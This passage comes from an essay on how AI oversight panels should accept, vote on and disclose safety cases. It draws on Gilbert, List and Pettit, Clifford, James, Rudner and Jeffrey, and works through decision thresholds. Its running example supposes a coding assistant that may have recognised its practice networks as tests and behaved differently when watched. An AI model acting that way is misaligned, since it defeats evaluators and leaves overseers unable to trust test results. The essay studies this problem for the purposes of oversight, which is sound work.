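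An overseer could still rely on that premise for the pilot but refuse to rely on it for the public release. If the premise is wrong, the company can cut off 200 logged customers within minutes, but it might take weeks to withdraw the assistant from other companies' products. The two decisions are consistent because each is only about what the overseer is willing to rely on for that purpose.

However, the members' confidence in the premise should be the same in both decisions. If they said they were 90% sure at the pilot meeting and 60% sure at the release meeting, with no new evidence in between, then the decision they wanted shaped at least one of those figures. An auditor could look for this by comparing the confidence that members reported for the same premise in different decisions.

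A company might also quote an approval out of context. Once an overseer has accepted the premise that the assistant didn't recognise its tests, the company can present this premise as a finding when it applies to sell the assistant to hospitals. Each approval should therefore name the use for which the overseer relied on each premise, so that a new use requires a new decision.

### What a committee believes

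So far the believer has been a single reviewer, but most overseers are committees. On the simplest view, which Cohen shared, "the committee believes it" is a figurative way of saying that most of its members, or most of its official representatives, believe it. Margaret Gilbert has argued against this view since the 1980s. In one of her examples, Joe remarks to Karen that it's a lovely day, and she politely agrees. When they meet Fred, who complains about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" This seems true even if neither Joe nor Karen personally likes the weather.

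In Gilbert's account, people collectively believe a claim p when they have jointly committed to believe it as a body. Roughly, they commit to speak and act in the relevant settings as a single believer would. A person can drop a personal commitment by changing their mind, but normally nobody can leave a joint commitment unless the others agree. Members therefore have standing to rebuke one another for denying the group's view while speaking as members. A member who disagrees can still say, "Personally, I doubt whether p."

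Gilbert's account doesn't require any member to hold the group's view. Gilbert and Pilchman mention that people may go along with a view because they want the discussion to end, or because they defer to someone powerful or want to please them. They are describing groups in general, but the description is uncomfortable for a company's safety committee. Five members could collectively believe that a model is safe while each privately doubted it and assumed the others knew better.

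Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, replies that what Gilbert describes is a kind of acceptance, because a group adopts such a view as a means to its goals, which is not how proper belief works. He warns that if people treat it as belief, groups will often appear to change their minds for irrelevant reasons. For example, an overseer might approve the assistant in March and withdraw the approval in June because hospitals have started to use it. The change makes sense if the approval was an acceptance, because more is now at stake, but it looks irrational if the approval expressed a belief about what the assistant can do, since nobody has learned anything new about its abilities.

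Gilbert and Pilchman answer with the case of six strangers in a train compartment. One says it's too stuffy, and the others agree. The six now collectively believe that it's stuffy, but writers such as Wray define acceptance as something willed. The six became a group only by agreeing, so no group existed beforehand to will it. Even an established group, such as a philosophy department in a long meeting, can arrive at a shared view without deciding to adopt one.

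Gilbert and Pilchman don't conclude that collective belief is ordinary belief. The philosopher Raul Hakli has argued that a group can form a view at will, which individuals supposedly can't do. If he is right, what Gilbert describes may be neither belief nor acceptance as philosophers usually define them. This doesn't surprise Gilbert and Pilchman, because philosophers developed both concepts by studying individuals, and groups needn't share the features of individual belief. They would rather study groups on their own terms, much as Plato examined justice in the city separately from justice in a person.

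Gilbert and Pilchman's advice about method is sound, but an oversight panel differs greatly from the strangers on the train. It exists before it decides, and its rules specify whose votes count and what makes a decision final. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that a group can have a will of its own when it has established one, for instance by agreeing on a resolution. A formal approval therefore looks like acceptance even by the test they use against Wray.

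The train example does fit the assumptions that a panel picks up over time. After several smooth reviews, its members may come to assume that the developer is careful, although nobody proposed this or voted on it. That assumption can influence later decisions, and members may find it hard to withdraw because there is no decision to reverse. A chair can address this by asking members what they are assuming and putting each assumption to a vote.

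It also matters which members decide. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, describes a group of ten in which an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one. If the two experts say yes and the other eight say no, the group's answer is yes, by ten points to eight. Broncano-Berrocal thinks that groups have beliefs and that these depend on their members' beliefs, but even on this view an outsider can't tell from the group's position what most members think. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, has the final say, so the company could accept a safety case even if every member of its Safety Advisory Group had recommended against it.

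### When a panel accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion

Suppose a panel of three is deciding whether the coding assistant may proceed, and all three agree that it may do so only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards are sound. Member A thinks both conditions hold. B thinks only that the tests were adequate, and C thinks only that the safeguards are sound.

| Member | Were the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards sound? | May the assistant proceed? |
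|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority is not, because it affirms both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. If the panel votes on each premise and then draws the conclusion, the assistant proceeds, but if the panel votes only on the conclusion, it refuses the assistant.

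List and Pettit also describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. The measure makes sense only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise gets two votes out of three even though all three reject the measure. An oversight panel that votes separately on three premises could likewise approve a model that every member considers unsafe.

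With two premises and three members, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9%, produce the conflict. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List reports that in large groups the share approaches 25% if every combination is equally likely, and 12.5% if every distribution of opinion is equally likely. He cautions that these figures don't show how often real groups run into the conflict.

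Safety cases usually have more than two premises, which makes the conflict much more likely. Suppose a case has ten premises and each of the three members has a 90% chance of accepting each one, independently of the other members and the other premises. The panel would then approve the case about 75% of the time if it voted on the premises, but only about 28% of the time if it voted on the conclusion. Real opinions aren't independent, so the gap would probably be smaller, but a panel could reverse many of its decisions just by changing what it votes on.

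A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that when the propositions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

- handle every possible combination of consistent individual judgments
- count all members equally
- settle every proposition by the same rule
- leave no proposition undecided
- always produce a consistent result

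Discussion may bring the members' views closer together. A panel could also require a large majority for each proposition and leave undecided any that fall short. Otherwise it has to give priority to either the premises or the conclusion.

List compares how often voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion reach the right answer. If each member judges each premise correctly 65% of the time, then when both premises are true, a member recognises this only about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). A large group that votes on the conclusion will therefore nearly always reject a safe system, while one that votes on the premises will nearly always approve it. This favours premise voting when members are competent to judge each part of the case but find it hard to put the parts together.

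Conclusion voting does better than premise voting when members can tell that something is wrong but can't say where. List's example is the board of a space agency that must decide whether a shuttle is free of serious risk. If one component is faulty, each expert may sense the danger but blame a different component, so every component passes its vote and the board declares the shuttle safe. Suppose each member of a three-person panel has a 60% chance of noticing that something is wrong, and those who notice blame one of ten components at random. Conclusion voting would catch the fault about 65% of the time, and premise voting about 10%.

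Doubts about AI systems often resemble the shuttle example. A reviewer may find it odd that the assistant failed every trial in much the same way, but not know whether the practice networks, the tools or the assistant itself was responsible. When a system is safe only if every premise holds, conclusion voting is also the more cautious method, because any majority for the conclusion has accepted all the premises. It will block some safe systems, but an overseer that considers a wrong approval much worse than a delay should let the vote on the conclusion decide.

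The panel should still record its votes on the premises, or the company won't know why its case failed. In *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, Iuliano similarly recommends that juries give an overall verdict together with answers to written questions. In a special verdict, by contrast, jurors answer separate factual questions and the judge derives the result, which can be one the jurors themselves would reject.

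With the panel of A, B and C, the company could see from the record that satisfying either B or C would be enough. If it repairs the safeguards to B's satisfaction, the assistant will pass by two votes to one, even though C will still think, perhaps rightly, that the tests were inadequate.

### Is a safety claim a claim to knowledge?

In 2024 Kaas and Habli proposed a more demanding account. They argue that a developer who says a system is acceptably safe, and backs this with a proper safety case, claims to know that the system is safe, not merely to believe it. They start from the traditional idea that knowledge is justified true belief. To rule out lucky guesses, they add that the belief must come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.

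Kaas and Habli's main example is a system that predicts when patients in intensive care are ready to come off a ventilator. The claim that it is safe in a particular hospital is fallible, because a safety case consists of informal argument and new facts can overturn the claim. For example, staff who haven't been trained to use the system could make it unsafe. Kaas and Habli also separate facts from values. Someone has to judge how strong a lift's cables ought to be, but once that standard exists, whether the cables meet it is a matter of fact.

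This view is attractive mainly because it makes speakers responsible for how their audience understands them. Most people who hear "this system is safe" assume that the speaker knows it. The view also suits a safety case that reviewers have fully checked, since the overseer may then know that the system is safe and accept the case on that basis.

Claiming knowledge is less useful to an overseer that must decide on an unfinished case. The overseer would have to show that its way of forming beliefs is reliable, and frontier AI has no long record of safety cases that turned out to be right or wrong. Even after 30 approvals without a serious accident, the accident rate could still be about 10%, by the 3/n rule. An overseer that claimed to know anyway would be hiding the gap in the evidence that made the decision difficult. Acceptance lets it act while admitting the gap.

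The two accounts are largely compatible because they mostly describe different acts. A developer makes a factual claim, and Kaas and Habli describe how strong that claim is. The overseer then decides whether to rely on the claim, a decision that also depends on what would happen if the claim were false.

### What the overseer has to disclose

An overseer can sincerely approve a system without believing it is safe, as long as it doesn't mislead people about what it believes. Suppose its members are 80% confident that an assistant is safe and approve a pilot. If they publish that figure, they mislead nobody, but if they announce that they have "found the assistant safe", they mislead the public, even if the approval was sensible. Being open doesn't make an approval justified, though. If most members thought the assistant was dangerous but approved it under pressure from a minister, they could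 be completely open about this and still have no justification for the decision.

Letting members approve a system without believing it is safe does have a drawback. People can decide to accept a claim but can't decide to believe it, so requiring belief would give members some protection against pressure. Without that requirement, a launch date or a powerful colleague can more easily influence the result. Disclosure can restore some of that protection by making members explain their reasons to people outside the oversight body.

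An oversight body needs to word its acceptance carefully. As Gilbert and Pilchman note, "I accept that" often means "I believe that" in everyday speech, so a notice stating that the panel "accepts that the assistant is safe" will probably mislead its readers. Leaving out the panel's doubts can mislead them too. Alston describes a man who goes to find the source of a noise in the kitchen and reports, "I believe the faucet is leaking." His wife takes this to mean that he doesn't know, because people normally make the strongest statement they can support. For the same reason, readers of an approval that mentions no doubt will assume there was none.

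Alston takes this rule from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose rules of conversation Kaas and Habli use to judge how well people communicate about safety. Among other things, the rules require speakers to give as much information as the listener needs and to say only what they have adequate evidence for. An overseer can follow them without claiming to know that the system is safe.

Suppose that the company repairs its safeguards, B is satisfied, and the panel approves the pilot by two votes to one. An honest notice would state that the approval covers 200 logged customers and no other use. It would report that the members were between 60% and 90% confident that the assistant cannot break into a defended network, and that nobody outside the company has rerun the tests. It would also list the company's ability to cut off access within minutes as a reason the panel approved the pilot, not as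 evidence about what the assistant can do. The panel could include all of this in a broader statement of what it understands about the system.

Members should write down how confident they are before they discuss the case. Gilbert and Pilchman think it plausible that people with no view of their own will tend to adopt the group's view once they have joined in it. After six months of defending the pilot, A and B may feel surer of the assistant than the evidence warrants, and they could mistake the extra confidence for something they learned from the pilot. They could check for this by comparing their confidence with what they first wrote down.

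The notice should also give C's dissent and her reason for it, which is that the assistant may have recognised the practice networks. Some panels will resist this for fear that publishing a disagreement will weaken public confidence or make members reluctant to speak freely. Both could happen, especially inside a company, where a dissenter may worry about her job. The panel could withhold her name, provided the board or the regulator knows who made the objection, and could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. But if it left out the objection altogether, readers would wrongly assume that the members had agreed, and any confidence they gained from the notice would be based on that assumption.

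Publishing C's dissent doesn't undermine the panel's decision. On Gilbert's account, C can tell customers that she personally disagrees without breaking her commitment to her colleagues, though she would break it if she told them, speaking for the panel, that it considers the assistant unsafe. Her objection is also a defeater that the others have not answered, so if the pilot's logs show that the assistant behaves differently on real networks, the panel will already know which of its premises to stop relying on.

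## May high stakes justify acceptance when the evidence does not settle the matter?

When A and B approved the pilot, nobody had answered C's objection that the assistant may have recognised its tests. They could still point out that refusing would leave 200 customers without a useful tool, and that the company could cut off access within minutes if something went wrong. These facts describe the consequences of the decision, but they don't make it more likely that the assistant is unable to break into a network. William Clifford and William James disagreed in the nineteenth century about whether such considerations can ever make up for missing evidence, and philosophers of science later had a similar argument about experts who advise governments.

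### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. It has often needed repairs, and he has heard doubts about whether it is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, trusts in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

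Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. Sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he got his belief by stifling doubts he should have investigated. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely and nobody finds the owner out. He says the owner is still exactly as guilty, because his right to the belief depends on how he came by it, which is the same in both versions.

Most legal systems partly depart from Clifford's standard, since they punish a careless driver who kills someone more heavily than an equally careless driver who doesn't. But his standard is better for judging an overseer, because a panel that approves systems carelessly will look competent until the first accident.

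The shipowner did have some evidence. Under the rule for repeated successes that Littlewood and Strigini discussed, someone who knew only that the ship had completed all 50 of its voyages should put its chance of completing the next one at 51 in 52. That leaves about a 2% chance that it sinks with everyone on board. The owner also knew about the ship's age and repairs, which made its past voyages a poorer guide to the next.

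The shipowner might have replied that he should be judged by what he does, not by what he believes, since he could be certain of his ship and still have her inspected. Clifford agreed that he should have her inspected, but doubted that anyone who already held a strong belief, or wanted to hold it, could investigate it fairly. The same doubt applies to a company committee that reviews a model it hopes to launch.

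Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". But he also wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because acting and watching the results is how they get evidence that may justify belief later. Klein (2015), in *Science, Religion, and "The Will to Believe"*, agrees with the historian David Hollinger that James caricatured Clifford as someone who would always wait for overwhelming evidence. Clifford could have allowed early approval of a monitored pilot, provided the panel estimated the probabilities honestly, which his shipowner failed to do because he was suppressing his doubts.

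### Whether James's conditions hold for an overseer

In his 1896 lecture *The Will To Believe*, James replied to Clifford that our "passional nature", by which he meant our hopes, fears and loyalties, may legitimately settle some questions that the intellect can't. For this to be legitimate, the choice between two hypotheses must be live, forced, momentous and impossible to settle on intellectual grounds. Klein treats this last requirement as a fourth condition, which holds when the choice must be made before anyone can gather the evidence.

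A choice is live when both hypotheses seem like real possibilities to the person choosing, which James measured by that person's willingness to act. An overseer meets this condition only if it could bring itself to refuse. If a company has announced the launch date and none of its committee members can imagine asking for a delay, "unsafe" is a dead hypothesis for them and their review is a formality. James treated liveness as a fact about the individual thinker. That is too lenient for an institution, because a company could make "unsafe" a dead hypothesis by appointing only enthusiasts, and this wouldn't give the committee any right to ignore the possibility.

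A choice is momentous when the opportunity is unique, the stake is large and the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join the explorer Nansen on a North Pole expedition. Decisions about AI systems often have large stakes, but the opportunity is seldom unique, because a company that is refused can usually apply again within months. Refusing a release is also easier to reverse than allowing one, especially if users can download the model.

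James's condition that a choice be momentous has an odd consequence for a well-designed pilot. He called a choice trivial if the person can reverse it when it proves unwise, and he thought we should leave trivial questions open until the evidence comes in. If the company can end the pilot within minutes, the choice to approve it is closer to trivial by his definition, and his permission to decide early no longer covers it. Yet the power to end the pilot is one of the best reasons to approve it. James was asking when a person may believe something. An overseer deciding what to accept doesn't need the choice to be momentous, but does need its mistakes to do little harm, or at least less harm than waiting would.

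The hardest condition to apply is that the choice is forced, with no third possibility. Someone told to go out with or without an umbrella can stay at home, so that choice isn't forced. But in another of James's examples, which Klein quotes, a man who doubts whether he needs to insure his house leaves it uninsured, just as he would if he were sure he didn't need to. His choice about insurance is forced even though he can suspend judgement about whether he needs it.

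"Not yet" is a third attitude, alongside belief and disbelief. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) models an agent who must believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement on each live hypothesis. Whether "not yet" is also a third action depends on what happens during the wait. If reviewers have read half of the test logs and will finish in two weeks, "not yet" is a real alternative to yes and no. But if the panel is waiting for another year of the same tests, which the assistant may recognise as tests, it has refused the assistant without admitting it. A panel that says "not yet" should therefore name the evidence it is waiting for and the date it expects to have it.

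Delaying a decision can also have the same effect as accepting the safety case, because a developer that needs no approval can release its model while a public body is still deciding. An overseer can treat waiting as the cautious choice only if the developer cannot deploy the system further in the meantime.

Overseers often have more choices than the people in James's examples. They can approve a smaller release, remove one of the system's tools, or restrict the system to networks whose owners have agreed. The choice between full approval and refusal may look forced only because nobody has proposed anything in between.

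James himself thought most questions of fact could wait. In his view, scientists were seldom so rushed that they had to risk believing a premature theory, whereas law courts have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. An overseer must answer a factual question, as a scientist does, but by a deadline, as a court does. It shouldn't, however, adopt the attitude of the judge who told James that few cases were worth much time and that the great thing was to get them out of the way.

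### James's two arguments

Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, finds two separate arguments in James, one much more useful to an overseer than the other.

Some beliefs help to make themselves true. James's example is a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. If he is confident, he will jump well and survive, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate and fall. Magnus calls this power of belief "doxastic efficacy". Some of James's critics say that the climber does have evidence, namely his own confidence and its known effects. Magnus answers that this evidence comes too late. If the climber's chance of survival equals his degree of confidence, any degree of confidence will turn out to be accurate, so he can't use the evidence to choose one.

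Magnus then adds a 10% chance that a gust of wind ruins the jump. The climber's probability of survival is now 0.9 times his confidence that he will survive, so his belief can be perfectly accurate only if he is certain he will die, in which case he will. Most people would choose full confidence, which is slightly too optimistic but gives a 90% chance of living.

This argument gives little support to accepting a safety case. The panel's confidence doesn't affect whether the assistant can break into a defended network. If anything, a confident panel might ask for less monitoring and leave the public in more danger.

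Trust can change how people cooperate. James describes a few robbers who can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to fight alone. If the passengers had all believed that everyone would resist, the robbery would have been stopped. A developer may report problems more openly to an overseer that treats it as honest, and two companies may each pause only if they trust the other to do so. But claims about cooperation are a small part of most safety cases. Magnus also points out that believing a belief is effective doesn't make it effective, so an overseer would still need evidence that its trust had this effect.

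James's other argument, about the risk of error, applies much more widely. He observed that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are separate commands. A person who believes nothing will never believe a falsehood, but will also miss every truth. Clifford put avoiding error first, and James thought this was a preference like any other. He compared it to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever to avoid being wounded.

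An overseer can also make two kinds of mistake. If it refuses every system, it will never approve a dangerous one, but it will turn away all the safe ones. For the coding assistant's pilot, the possible results are these:

| Decision | If the assistant can't break into a defended network | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the pilot | 200 customers get a useful tool, and the logs show how it behaves in real use | A customer with no hacking skill may get into somebody's network before the company cuts off access |
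| Refuse the pilot | Customers go without the tool, and nobody collects the logs | The overseer prevents a break-in |

Magnus limits such a comparison to what the panel would gain or lose by each decision if the claim were true and if it were false. How pleasant it would be for the claim to be true is irrelevant. The company might go bankrupt if its only product turned out to be dangerous, which gives its employees a reason to hope that the assistant is safe but gives the panel no reason to approve it. But if a mistaken refusal would bankrupt the company, the panel may count that as a harm of refusal, although it may be small compared with the harm to a hospital whose network goes down.

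Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, the critics whom Magnus answers, also argue that believing on weak evidence can become a habit. They compare someone who does it "just this once" to a dieter who makes one exception and then another. Magnus replies that people do manage to make only occasional exceptions, and that evidence always leaves some room for error, so nobody can avoid the risk altogether. He adds that a scientific community can tolerate a few members who believe things too early, because the others disagree with them and keep testing.

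That last reply is less convincing when applied to an overseer. Colleagues can restrain a scientist who believes something too early, but an overseer's approval takes effect even if most experts disagree. Other companies will also cite the approval when their own evidence is weak. The panel can reduce this danger by recording which stakes led it to go ahead, so that the next company has to show the same stakes in its own case.

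### How strong is strong enough?

Philosophers of science know James's argument about error as the argument from inductive risk, after a phrase of Carl Hempel's. The usual version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets it out in steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
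2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that its probability is high enough.
3. That decision presupposes a value judgement.
4. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner argues that the strength of evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. People demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists required before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

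Choosing a confidence level for even a routine statistic requires a judgement of this kind. The coding assistant's 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but only below about 1 in 650 at 99%. Rudner noted that statisticians had settled on a few standard levels by habit, and that there was "nothing sacred" about them.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the argument's conclusion follows from its premises but rejected the first premise, that scientists accept hypotheses. He proposed that they should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting them to somebody else. His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same evidence might be strong enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for children. The scientist can't tell from the hypothesis that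 the batch is free of virus who will receive it, and so can't work out how serious a mistake would be. Someone who knows how the vaccine will be used has to weigh both the probability and the seriousness of a mistake, and decide.

Jeffrey illustrates the calculation with a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If a good skate would be as good as a soaking would be bad, the skater should try the ice. Jeffrey remarks that the skater can't adjust the risk to match his confidence, because he can't arrange to fall only part of the way in. An overseer can often adjust the risk, for example by allowing access for 200 customers when it would not allow it for a million. It can therefore match its approval to its confidence more closely than the skater can match his decision to his.

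Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should just report a probability. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. But a reviewer can be 80% confident that the assistant is safe without accepting any further claim about her confidence, much as a person can be cold without holding any belief about being cold.

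Rudner's defenders have found better answers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that advisers have to report their results in a particular form. If their own confidence is vague or falls between two grades on an official scale, they must decide which way to round. Anthropic faced a similar decision when it moved its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". It had to judge how much extra uncertainty was enough to change the word, and whether wrongly alarming readers was worse than wrongly reassuring them.

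Heather Douglas's answer concerns the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recalls that philosophers once hoped theories could be justified by reason and evidence alone, even if values influenced how scientists discovered them. In a 2000 article, she showed why this is difficult, using a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about how many contained tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to decide whether it shows a tumour. Saying yes risks needless regulation, while saying no risks missing a cause of cancer.

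The people or models that grade AI tests have similar problems. For example, the assistant might find a working password during one trial but stop before using it. The company keeps its record of 3,000 clean trials only if the graders count this as a failed break-in. Graders may have made dozens of such choices by the time the overseer hears that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

A follower of Jeffrey could ask the graders to report the result both ways for each doubtful choice. This is good advice when only one or two choices matter, but ten doubtful choices produce 1,024 possible combinations, and no panel will read them all. The graders therefore have to settle some of the choices themselves, and to do so they need to know which kind of mistake the overseer more wants to avoid.

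As Magnus explains Douglas's view, values may help decide how much evidence is enough to accept a theory (an indirect role), but they may never serve as a reason to think it true (a direct role). A grader may therefore count the stolen password as a success because missing a dangerous ability would be worse than a false alarm, but the company's need for a clean record doesn't justify counting it as a failure.

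### Dividing the work between evaluators and overseers

Jeffrey is probably right that the overseer, rather than the evaluator, should make the final decision. An evaluator who tests the assistant doesn't know everywhere it will be used and usually has no authority to decide how much danger the public should face. If the evaluator reports only that the assistant is "safe", the overseer can't tell whether that means safe enough for monkeys or for children. A range of probabilities is more useful because the overseer can apply it to several uses.

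Douglas's point still affects how evaluators should work. Before testing starts, the overseer should tell them which errors it considers worse, so that they settle doubtful results consistently. They should also report which choices most affected their conclusions. Otherwise, evaluators might count every doubtful result as dangerous, and the overseer, not knowing this, might add its own safety margin. It would then refuse systems that neither would have refused alone. It can also accept systems that neither would have accepted alone, if each relies on the other to be careful.

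The House of Commons business committee has proposed that AISI supply the evidence and ministers decide which risks to accept, which is close to Jeffrey's view. But if Douglas is right, AISI will need guidance from ministers before it produces the evidence, because its testers can't grade doubtful cases without taking some view of the risks.

### When to stop looking for evidence

In *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak examines when it is rational to commit to a course of action without first looking for more evidence. She treats a willingness to do this as the core of faith, religious or otherwise. On the standard theory of rational choice, getting more evidence before deciding never makes the decision worse on average if getting it has no drawbacks, a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Committing early therefore makes sense only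 if waiting has a drawback, such as leaving customers without a tool they need.

Buchak found another reason, which applies to people who are more averse to risk than the standard theory allows. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person uses a weight lower than that probability, such as its square.

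Suppose refusing the pilot is worth 5 for certain, and approving it is worth 10 if the assistant is safe and 0 if it isn't. An overseer that is 80% confident the assistant is safe, and that squares its probabilities, values approval at 10 × 0.8², or 6.4, so it would approve. Now suppose it can first run a free test, which has a two-thirds chance of raising its confidence to 90% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 60%. At 60%, approval would be worth only 3.6, so the overseer would refuse. Before the test, the plan to run it and follow the result has a 93.3% chance of yielding at least 5 and a 60% chance of yielding 10, so the overseer values the plan at about 6.2 (5 × 0.933² + 5 × 0.6²). Because this is less than 6.4, the overseer does better by its own standards if it approves the pilot without running the test.

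This is because a bad result would probably be misleading. After one, the overseer would reject the assistant while still thinking it more likely safe than not. But a test that was certain to show whether the assistant was safe would have a value of 8.2 by the same calculation, and the overseer should run it. Buchak's argument therefore applies when confidence is already high and no available evidence would come close to settling the question. C's objection implies roughly that situation if the only available tests are ones the assistant might recognise.

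An overseer should rarely rely on this argument by itself. Some philosophers think that a theory's advising people to turn down free evidence is a sign that the theory is flawed, and the people who bear the risk could fairly ask why the overseer didn't want to know. The example also assigns an unsafe release a value of 0 rather than a negative value. If it were worth −50, the value of approval would be about −12, and the overseer would refuse the pilot with or without the test.

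The argument also does not excuse the panel from reading the pilot's logs, because it only concerns evidence sought before acting. Clifford held that people should not inquire into a question once and then treat it as settled. James, who thought any belief might need correcting, would have agreed.

### Taking risks for other people

James rejected Clifford's rule when his own stake was important enough to give him "the right to choose my own form of risk". Overseers can't claim that right, because they choose risks for other people. They are more like Clifford's shipowner, who stayed ashore while the emigrants drowned, than the climber who risks only his own life when he leaps. Axtell argues in *An inductive risk account of the ethics of belief* that treating believers as choosing only their own risks begs the question against Clifford, whose case rests on what beliefs do to others. He adds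 that James later said faith must go with "the full consciousness of responsibilities and risks".

Magnus's main scientific example is Barry Marshall's work on peptic ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors blamed ulcers on excess stomach acid, but Marshall suspected a bacterium. The evidence was mixed, and piglets infected with the bacterium had shown no effect. Marshall drank a vial of it, became ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus concludes that a good scientist may believe something before the evidence is in. Although Marshall could risk his own health, the constraints of clinical practice kept him from treating ulcer patients with antibiotics until he had done the experiment and published it. Magnus thinks such constraints are important.

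This objection rules out any appeal to James's right to choose a risk, but it doesn't refute the argument about error. In Rudner's example, approving a toxic drug would harm strangers, and so would mistakenly refusing a drug they needed. Still, the overseer can't justify an approval just by adding up the harms and benefits, because they fall on different people. The coding assistant's customers and its maker get most of the benefit, while the people whose networks it might enter get none and can ask what entitles anyone to put them in danger.

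Consent is the most direct answer, where the overseer can get it. The 200 customers can agree to join the pilot after reading C's objection. Clifford's emigrants had agreed to sail, but their agreement counted for little because nobody had told them about the ship's condition. The customers can consent only to risks to themselves, though, and nobody has asked the owners of other networks. The company could expose fewer people without their consent by letting the assistant connect only to networks whose owners have agreed, but it couldn't enforce that limit on a model that anyone can download.

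An overseer needs a mandate to accept risks on behalf of people who can't be asked. Governments license medicines and approve bridges without unanimous consent, because one person's veto would impose costs on everyone else. A regulator that a legislature has authorised to weigh those costs has a standing that even an expert company safety committee lacks. But a mandate only establishes who may decide, and an authorised regulator can still decide badly. A mandate also applies only within a country's borders. The British Parliament can authorise a regulator to accept risks for people in Britain, but a model released there may harm people in Brazil, who had no say in choosing that Parliament.

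Accountability gives the people at risk some control over how the overseer uses its authority. The shipowner explained himself to nobody and collected his insurance money when the ship sank. An accountable overseer has to publish its reasons, answer objections and face consequences if it was careless. Holding the overseer to account afterwards works poorly for the worst disasters, which may leave nobody to do it, so where those are possible the overseer has to answer objections before it approves the system. And if Clifford was right that a safe arrival doesn't excuse the owner, outside reviewers should also examine some approvals of systems that have so far caused no harm.

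## How probable must safety be before accepting beats waiting?

An overseer with a mandate to take risks for other people still has to decide how large a risk to take. Rudner held that more harmful mistakes call for stronger evidence, but he did not say how much stronger. An overseer can work this out with simple arithmetic, but the answer depends on whether the alternative to accepting the system is to refuse it for good or to wait for a better check.

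### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, B the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and L the loss from releasing it if it isn't. If refusing has a value of zero, accepting has an average value of (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). For Jeffrey's skater, B and L are equal, so he should try the ice whenever it is more likely to hold than to break.

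Now suppose a conclusive check is coming, and that waiting for it reduces the benefit of a safe system by D, because customers go without the system in the meantime. An overseer that waits gains B − D if the system is safe and nothing if it isn't, so waiting is worth (1 − p)(B − D). Accepting now is better only when p is below D/(D + L).

B no longer appears in this second formula, because an overseer that waits still gets most of the benefit later. If a developer stresses how useful its model will be, that is a reason not to refuse the model, but it is a reason to release it before the check only if the usefulness increases what is lost by waiting.

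Suppose B is 100, D is 5 and L is 10,000. Accepting beats refusing when p is below about 1%, but beats waiting only when p is below about 0.05%. At a p of 0.5%, accepting is worth 49.5 and waiting is worth about 94.5. A company that compares release only with refusal can therefore make a poor decision look like a good one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents for a real frontier model.

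The probability p also differs from the failure rate in a test. The coding assistant's 3,000 clean trials suggest that it succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts under test conditions. If panel members suspect that it recognised the practice networks, they may still think it 20% likely that the safety claim is false.

In the pilot, the members were between 60% and 90% confident, which puts p between 10% and 40%. Accepting beats refusing only if L is less than 9 times B when p is 10%, or less than 1.5 times B when p is 40%. The approval therefore depends on how much harm the assistant could do to or through 200 customers. The panel should treat L as an average over everything an unsafe assistant might do, including the small chance of a very large loss.

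### When the check can be wrong

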